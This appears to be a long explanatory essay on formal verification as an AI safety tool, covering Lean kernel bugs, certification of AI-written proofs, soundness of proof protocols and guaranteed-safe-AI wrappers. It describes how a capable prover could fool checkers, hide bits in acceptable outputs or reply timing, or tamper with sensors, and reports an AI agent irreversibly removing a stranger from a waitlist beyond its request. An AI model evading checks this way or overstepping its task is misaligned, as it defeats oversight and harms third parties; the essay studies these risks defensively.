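In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to running programs from strangers, and named the technique proof-carrying code. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only its own block of memory. The stranger then sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy.

The owner's computer reads the program and derives a logical formula that is true only if every step obeys the policy. If the program writes to cell i of a block with 100 cells, the formula includes the condition that i is between 0 and 99 whenever the program reaches that step. The computer then checks that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the program can run at full speed without monitoring.

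The owner's computer derives the formula itself, so the author cannot substitute an easier one. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes too, and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy. The author may need great skill to find the proof, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

### Lean's kernel

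Mathematicians use proof assistants that divide the work in the same way. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Nobody will read a proof that long, so confidence in it has to come from the checker.

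When someone writes a proof in Lean, a large program called the elaborator turns it into a proof term, which spells out every step. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the proof term. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B, and returns (b, a). The kernel checks that the returned pair has the type "B and A".

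An error in the elaborator may produce a bad proof term, but the kernel should reject it. De Moura (2026) describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, and an AI that writes proofs is untrusted in the same way. Even one error in the kernel can be serious, because Lean has a statement called False from which every other statement follows. A kernel that accepts one proof of False can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

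### The kernel bugs of July 2026

Very few soundness bugs turned up in Lean for many years. Then strong AI models became good at finding bugs, and in July 2026 Lean's developers had to repair the kernel twice within a week.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean lets authors include metaprograms, programs that construct proofs and definitions. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to make it accept a proof of False. Such a metaprogram could already do this in cruder ways, so the bug added no new kind of attack. The bug did not affect comparator, the separate tool that the developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs.

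The second bug led Lean to accept an invalid proof. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof because the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, where the disproof had an expression that broke the rules of the logic. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour.

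People who distrust the kernel can run the same proof through nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but a version only a week old had an unrelated bug that made it accept the expression in Kumar's disproof. The false proof therefore passed both checkers. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof.

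Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

Two checkers protect much less against an author who searches for errors than a simple calculation suggests. If each accepted one bad proof in a thousand at random and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But an author who knows both programs can look for a single proof that exploits an error in each. The second checker still helps, because the author has to find two bugs and combine them. It helps less if the checkers share code or ideas. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had carried over the kernel's treatment of these definitions.

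Some people proposed restricting Lean's metaprograms so that they couldn't express the attack. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. Restricting the tools that authors normally use would therefore block only some bad proofs, whereas soundness requires the kernel to reject all of them by itself, in its own process.

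The developers instead added the missing check, strengthened others and wrote tests based on the exploit. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found several more programming mistakes. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda would have caught every one. The public service for comparing proofs now runs nanoda by default and updates it daily.

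The assumption that failed in July was that the trusted base had no exploitable error. Strong models make such errors easier to find, which also helps the defenders, because the kernel is small and every repair lasts. A long search that finds no more errors would be reassuring, but it couldn't establish that the checker rejects every bad proof.

### A checker with a proof of its own

A verified checker comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean, but in July his proof did not yet cover the kind of definition that contained the bug. De Moura expects that finishing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

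Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a different approach. With Claude's help, he modified the checker nanoda to justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. If the checker replaced an expression e with e′, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. If it found that e had type t, it had to prove that the set for e was a member of the set for t. This would have made any proof it accepted trustworthy, even if the checker had bugs. The modified checker handled a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

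Breitner's later checker, con-leche, has a correctness proof that covers every input, so it does not need a new justification in set theory each time it runs. The proof also addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might allow a proof of False, even if it were implemented perfectly.

The correctness proof assumes set theory. If con-leche can never accept a false statement, then the logic it implements is consistent, meaning that it contains no proof of False. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Lean's logic is at least closely related to set theory, which mathematicians have studied for over a century. Hales describes a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms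 about very large sets. None of this depends on how capable the writer of the proofs is.

Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. The other cases he knew of were publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky. This is some evidence about how agents behaved in 2026, but later agents may behave differently. A sound checker is useful because nobody has to rely on the author's honesty.

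### Certifying the Riemann proof

The largest test of this approach came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

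Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four things to check in any AI-written Lean proof: that its formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics, that Lean can compile the code, that the code really establishes this statement, and that it does not exploit a kernel bug. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and certified the proof as correct.

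A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on that work more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit the proof.

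The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also tested the statement through its consequences. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that he combined the proof with other formal work to derive two inequalities about sums of divisors. They come from criteria by Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias and do not mention the zeta function. Lagarias's inequality is

$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n, \qquad H_n = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

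for every n ≥ 1, where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side about 28.32. A serious error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would probably have prevented the derivation from working. Someone who doesn't know what a zeta function is can still read the result and try it on small numbers.

Compiling the code took large machines and some caution. Buzzard examined Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. His own computer ran out of memory, so he needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof compiled without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof, a file of about 61 gigabytes.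 One rebuild in a sandbox without network access matched the file byte for byte.

The code might still have proved something other than Mathlib's statement, for instance by changing a definition or adding an axiom. To rule this out, the community wrote the statement alone in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one.

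Finally, the official kernel, the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, and several independent checkers all accepted the exported proof. They worked from an inert file, so hostile code in the original could not interfere with them. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so an AI from Anthropic helped check a proof by an AI from Anthropic. This would be a concern if the certification depended on Sutherland alone, but many other people reproduced the export and several groups contributed checkers.

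On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Finding a mistake in 940 pages of ordinary mathematical writing takes a very capable reader. The Riemann proof in Lean was much longer, but programs far less capable than its author could check it, and nanoda did so in less than half an hour.

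### Errors outside the proof

A valid proof about a program covers only what its statement describes. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. (A program that copied files without compressing them would satisfy this theorem too.)

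The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent then ran more than 105 million tests with malformed and unusual inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, although programs of this type have had such errors for decades. But it found that a small malicious file could crash the program by declaring an enormous size, because of a flaw in the code that reads archives, which nobody had verified.

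The same kind of file also exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the ordinary code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, a calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved a tiny one. The theorems about lean-zip were still true, but they covered the program as Lean defines it, not the runtime it needs to run. A verified proof checker has the same weakness if it runs on faulty software or hardware. Running several checkers written in different languages, as the community did for the Riemann proof, reduces this risk.

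Mismatched statements are also common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

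An expert can usually spot such a mismatch, but some formal statements are very long. In October the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the most complicated groups. Checking that the formal statement means what was intended would matter even more for a safety policy. No one had vetted a policy in advance the way experts had vetted Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, and a policy about an AI's effects on the world would have to describe the world.

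### When the written argument differs from the checked one

Even if the statement matches, the accompanying explanation may not match the formal proof. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, it published a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found differences. One lemma in the written proof bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five, so its result is weaker. Another bound differs in both what it states and how it is proved.

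Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no assurance about the written proof, though they do not dispute the theorem that Lean checked or claim that the written proof is wrong. Their small example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so the false argument appeared to have passed. Requiring an AI to keep revising until Lean accepts the proof encourages it to repair or replace a faulty argument.

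They also prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing, and that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result is about all possible texts, so an expert can still compare one short statement with its formal version, which is easy for many theorems.

Suppose an AI submits a program, a formal proof that the program never writes outside one folder, and a page explaining how the program works. If the checker accepts the proof, it guarantees that the program never writes outside that folder. This gives no reason to believe the explanation, even if every sentence in it looks like a summary of the proof.

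### Soundness against an unlimited author

A Lean proof includes every step, which can take 61 gigabytes. Interactive proofs can be much shorter, because the checker tests the author's answers to random questions instead of reading everything. The checker then has a small chance of accepting a false claim, but for some of these proofs that chance stays small even if the author has unlimited computing power.

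A good example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. Suppose an author, here called the prover, claims that

$$\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(x_1,\dots,x_n) = H$$

where g is a polynomial of degree at most d in each variable. All calculations take place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For n = 100 the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, so the checker cannot add them up.

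In the first round, the prover sends a one-variable polynomial p₁, which should equal the sum of g over every variable except x₁. The checker confirms that p₁ has degree at most d and that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = H. It then picks a random field element r₁ and asks the prover to show that the remaining sum, with x₁ = r₁, equals p₁(r₁). Each round fixes one more variable. After n rounds no sum is left, and the checker calculates g at a single point itself.

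For example, take g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ + 3 and calculate with remainders after division by 101. The four terms are 3, 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 17, but a dishonest prover claims 20. The honest first polynomial is 5X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17. To support the false total, the prover might send 8X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 14. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0, so the prover gets away with the lie if the checker picks 0, a 1 in 101 chance.

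Suppose the checker picks 10. The prover has to defend the value 86, although the true remaining sum is 56. It can send 40Y + 23, which gives 23 and 63, but the honest polynomial is 10Y + 23. The two polynomials also agree only at 0. If the checker picks any other number for Y, it catches the lie by calculating g itself. The prover's total chance of success is at most 2 in 101.

The general argument is the same. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so a false claim becomes true in a given round with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Adding this up over n rounds gives

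$$P(\text{checker accepts a false claim}) \le \frac{nd}{|F|}$$

With n = 100, d = 3 and a field of 2⁶¹ elements, the bound is 300/2⁶¹, or about 1.3 in 10¹⁶. The proof uses only a fact about how often two different polynomials can agree, so the bound holds even for a prover that could do any calculation instantly.

The bound holds only if the prover cannot predict the checker's random choices. In the example, a prover that knew the checker would pick 10 could send a false polynomial that agrees with the honest one at 10, then answer truthfully, and the checker would accept. So a capable AI could defeat the protocol by predicting the output of a poor random number generator or by tampering with the generator. It could also keep trying, but at the stated error rate, its chance of succeeding even once in a trillion independent attempts is at most about 1.3 in 10,000.

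### Soundness that needs a hard problem

Many practical proof systems avoid the conversation between prover and checker by using a hash function, which turns any message into a number that looks random. The prover applies the function to what it has written so far and so calculates the "random" choices itself. The result is a single document that anyone can check later.

The prover can now search in private. If a false polynomial leads to an unhelpful choice, the prover can change the polynomial slightly and try again. With d = 3 and 2⁶¹ field elements, each try in a round succeeds with probability up to 1.3 in 10¹⁸, so a billion billion tries could well be enough. Bitcoin miners together compute more hashes than that every second. A larger field can make this search hopeless, but the prover might know a faster method than trying polynomials one by one. Some false proofs would still pass,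 so soundness depends on nobody being able to find one.

In cryptography, computational soundness covers only provers with limited computing power, and it assumes that some problem is too hard for them. A safety guarantee based on it would therefore depend on the AI's capability, because people usually cannot prove that no fast method for solving the problem exists. They rely on nobody having found one, and a more capable AI might find one.

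### What the refuted hypothesis took away

The exponential-time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026, was one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems. A stronger version fell with it. In k-SAT, the more general form of 3-SAT, each clause has k variables. The stronger hypothesis said that for large k, no algorithm could do substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k, and even counts the solutions, in a time of roughly

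$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

as Computational Complexity reports. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute both hypotheses, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the hidden constant, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables.

Theorists had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other algorithms were close to the best possible. One example is the obvious method for finding k people in a network of n who all know each other, which checks every group of k and takes about nᵏ steps. If the exponential-time hypothesis were true, no method could do much better for large k. That argument no longer works, but its failure does not by itself provide a faster method. Fast algorithms for all problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, would require a far greater improvement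 than OpenAI's.

The new algorithm changes nothing in practice yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, working from OpenAI's paper, that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

The refutation breaks no deployed cryptography. Its designers rely on more specific assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring numbers of a certain size, rather than on the exponential-time hypothesis. An attacker could translate factoring into 3-SAT, but this adds too many variables, as it does with the Traveling Salesman problem. Schoolbook multiplication of two 1,024-bit numbers involves over a million products of single bits, so a formula built that way has over a million variables. Trying every combination would take vastly longer than trying every possible 1,024-bit factor, which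 is already infeasible.

A late November result came closer to systems in use. CBS News' *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had found a new attack on mathematical problems behind some encryption. The problems involve module lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra algebraic structure. Two current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on these problems to protect against future quantum computers.

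The attack does not break either standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that it would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concluded that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. The attack does show that making these systems larger adds much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but it is not yet known whether they will threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them.

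CIRG recommends continuing to move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level that each use allows and combining systems based on different mathematics. It also advises designing software so that its owners can replace a broken system quickly. Quick replacement would help a proof checker that relies on a hard problem only if its owners learn about an attack in time. If an AI found an attack first and kept it secret, the checker could approve an unsafe program before anyone knew to replace the broken system.

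## Can a formal wrapper guarantee what a general AI system does?

A sound proof checker can confirm that a program never writes outside one folder. To confirm that an AI system never causes a blackout or an epidemic, the checker would also need a formal description of the world and of the harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs, called guaranteed safe AI, that would supply both. In these designs, the AI can remain a black box because a wrapper around it checks its outputs before they affect anything.

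### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The wrapper consists of a world model that includes the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification and a verifier. Ideally, the specification sets risk limits that society has chosen through public deliberation. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can audit.

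Suppose an AI schedules the flow of power through an electrical grid. The world model might give the range of possible demand and how fast each line heats up. The specification might require the chance of any line overheating within a year to stay below one in a million. The AI proposes a schedule and a proof that the schedule meets this limit, and the verifier lets the schedule through only if the proof is valid.

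Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system obeys the specification for all inputs. The verifier may instead prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or produce an estimate that approaches a correct bound with more computing time. Such an estimate may be too low when someone uses it, because the computation may not have found the dangerous cases yet.

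The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should allow for more than can really happen, as the abstraction in a shield does.

The argument for this work is that tests cannot give the same assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is imperfect because an AI, unlike a bridge, can look for ways around its safeguards.

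### What a superintelligence cannot do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the strongest version of the claim: "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They want powerful AI systems to run only as proof-carrying code, on hardware that rejects any program without a valid proof. Dangerous machines would have similar checks. If terrorists used an AI to design a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones for spreading the virus would each require a proof of safety. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

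Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property cannot be proved from the axioms, some model of them violates it, and a strong enough AI may find the violation.

This works for a fully described computer with a finite number of states, although the proof may be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't carry over as easily to the physical world. If the axioms omit the width of a water tank's pipe, they also fit an imaginary tank that overflows. Nobody can then prove that the real tank won't overflow, even if its pipe is far too narrow to flood it.

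The same gap weakens the guarantee itself, because "provably impossible" means impossible only if the description is right.

### Modelling the physical world

Most of the critics' objections concern that description. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that engineers formally checked the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this ruled out only bugs in the program. It did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

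Biological effects are harder to predict. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

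Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues mainly that a model can be vague and still be sound in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. For a virus, Ammann would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect a person. The test errs on the side of caution, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

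This avoids simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentioned another, inserting a sequence directly into a human cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. Even the narrower test may be far off. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

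Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would make only those. Omohundro denied ever having proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe, but the 2023 paper did say that design software would not produce anything unless it was "provably safe for humans". The list is a smaller promise and a much better candidate for a guarantee, because whether a sequence is on it doesn't depend on how clever the customer is. Safety would still depend on the board's judgement and on keeping anyone from tampering with the machine or building another one.

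### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to write down what counts as harm. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter agreed that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the commenter asked how anyone could specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet through a series of innocent requests. The specification would have to describe every system the program might reach, including flaws nobody has found.

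A specification can easily omit ordinary harms too. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. It could not undo this. The user had not told it to remove anyone, and someone writing a specification for a booking assistant might not have thought to forbid doing so.

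Ammann proposes a specification for each application that would list the states the system must not enter, instead of a general definition of harm. Because the specification is explicit, different people could inspect and correct it. Ammann considers this suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for problems that depend on what particular people do. Ammann also excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open.

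Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current and near-future AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together protect a great deal, including the software and infrastructure that a hostile AI might attack. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not certify a general agent with an internet connection.

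A clever AI might also hide a message in an answer that meets the specification. If 1,024 schedules for the grid are equally acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, so its choice carries at most one bit.

This limit holds whatever the system's capability because it comes from counting the possible outputs. But it applies only to the answer itself, and one commenter noted that the AI might also send information through the timing of its reply. Designers could often make an answer unique by asking for the cheapest schedule and adding a tie-breaking rule, but proving that no cheaper schedule exists may be much harder than finding a good one.

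### Keeping the model current

A world model that is accurate when engineers certify it can be out of date a month later. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so world models may go out of date faster as AI becomes more capable. Dickson thinks we can hope at best for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Ammann replies that short periods may be enough. A certificate can expire, and the system then shuts down unless the verifier approves it again. While the system runs, a monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a cautious backup system if they differ.

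In one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced AI controls a machine while a simpler controller stands by. The verifier looks only one or two steps ahead, to check that the machine will be in a state from which the simple controller can still bring it to safety. Suppose a warehouse vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 metres a second, and its backup controller can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the AI makes one decision a second, the verifier lets the vehicle continue at that speed only when the wall is at least 20 metres away, because the vehicle will travel 10 metres before the next decision and may then need another 10 to stop.

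If oil on the floor reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop and may hit the wall. A monitor can prevent this only if it measures the floor's grip before the vehicle has to brake. Some harms have no safe fallback. For example, a backup controller cannot retract a toxin recipe once an AI has published it.

The guarantee holds only if the model is right, so monitoring for errors in the model is still useful. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which is too harsh. However, the monitor has to detect an error before the harm happens, and a more capable AI may leave less time for this.

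Ammann intends such wrappers for AI that may be too dangerous to interact with directly but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, and does not claim that they could contain a superintelligence. The resulting guarantee assumes a limit on the AI's capability, so it is not capability-independent.

Omohundro is more optimistic. In a comment on Dickson's post, he argued that physicists already have the complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. One reply was that engineers rarely work from those laws. They use separate approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors, and overbuild to suppress the effects they cannot model. An AI that could exploit the errors in these approximations might not need new physics.

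### A bound on harm when nobody knows the right model

A wrapper may not need to rely on a single world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that uses many possible models, which they call theories. Observations update each theory's prior probability to a posterior probability. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any action an agent proposes.

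A guardrail that averages the chance of harm across theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, can allow an action that is likely to cause harm under the true theory. Suppose theory A has a posterior of 70% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, theory B has 29% and implies 1%, and theory C has 1% and implies 60%. The weighted average is just under 1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. If C is true, the action has a 60% chance of causing harm.

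A cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among those theories, this estimate cannot be lower than the true probability. Bengio and colleagues rank theories by posterior and count a theory as plausible if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it.

Call the resulting set $S_\alpha$ and the true theory τ\*. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of τ\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

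$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \tau)$$

for every action and at every time.

The proof relies on the observations coming from the true theory. They can mislead by chance for a while, but the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory stays in the set. The observations need not be independent or follow a fixed distribution, so the bound still holds when the agent's own behaviour changes what it observes.

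If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the true theory eventually gets the highest posterior probability, and the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. The theorem does not give the amount of data this needs.

Both results require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If no theory on the list includes how an action causes harm, all of them may predict that it is safe, and more data will only move probability from one wrong theory to another. Designers can reduce this danger by including more theories, but this makes the guardrail more cautious. If the true theory has a prior of 10⁻³⁰ and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻³². The set could then include so many strange theories that at least one predicts disaster from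 almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 possible rules for the rewards. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With all 1,024 rules equally likely at first, the theorem's 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging.

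Even a guardrail that knew the true rule allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a total risk of about 93%. As with shields, limiting the risk of each step can still leave the total risk too high.

The bound also helps against sensor tampering. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when a sensor records harm make the same predictions while the sensor works. Both therefore fit the data equally well, and a small enough α will probably keep both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would favour the second theory.

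The theorem holds however clever the agent is, provided the posteriors are exact. Computing exact posteriors is usually infeasible, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with a neural network. They list ensuring that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator as an open problem. If an agent searches for actions for which the network's estimates are wrong, the guardrail has the same weakness as the filter in the first section.

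### Where the programme stood in 2026

Yoshua Bengio's more recent work relies less on a single bound. Lu and Bengio describe a design called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, forecasts the consequences of actions that a separate agent proposes. Developers train the Predictor so that the effects of its predictions on the world do not influence its reward. This is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people. In the training data, a company's statement that a product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, not that the product is safe.

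Lu and Bengio place the Predictor among several layers of defence, including permissions, independent checks and monitoring. They do not claim that the Predictor alone can guarantee safety.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) still supports the original programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research teams in its Safeguarded AI programme, which was still open for funding in September 2026. One part of the programme pays for a modelling language that can express several kinds of uncertainty. Hatfield-Dodds had replied to Ammann by calling guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asking for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a programme less than a year old.

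Dickson conceded that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications. The formal proofs of 2026 confirm that AI can help with proofs. They are much weaker evidence about models and specifications, because the Riemann proof started from a statement that experts had already vetted.

### Programs that can use only the rights they hold

A narrower wrapper can avoid modelling the world by controlling only what the agent may access. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one called TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. "Capability" in the title means an access right, such as permission to read a file, not how able the system is.

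The agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. In these programs, a function's type records which access rights it uses. The compiler checks these types before the program runs and rejects the program if a function uses a right its type does not allow. For example, an agent may get access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to carry that access out of the block.

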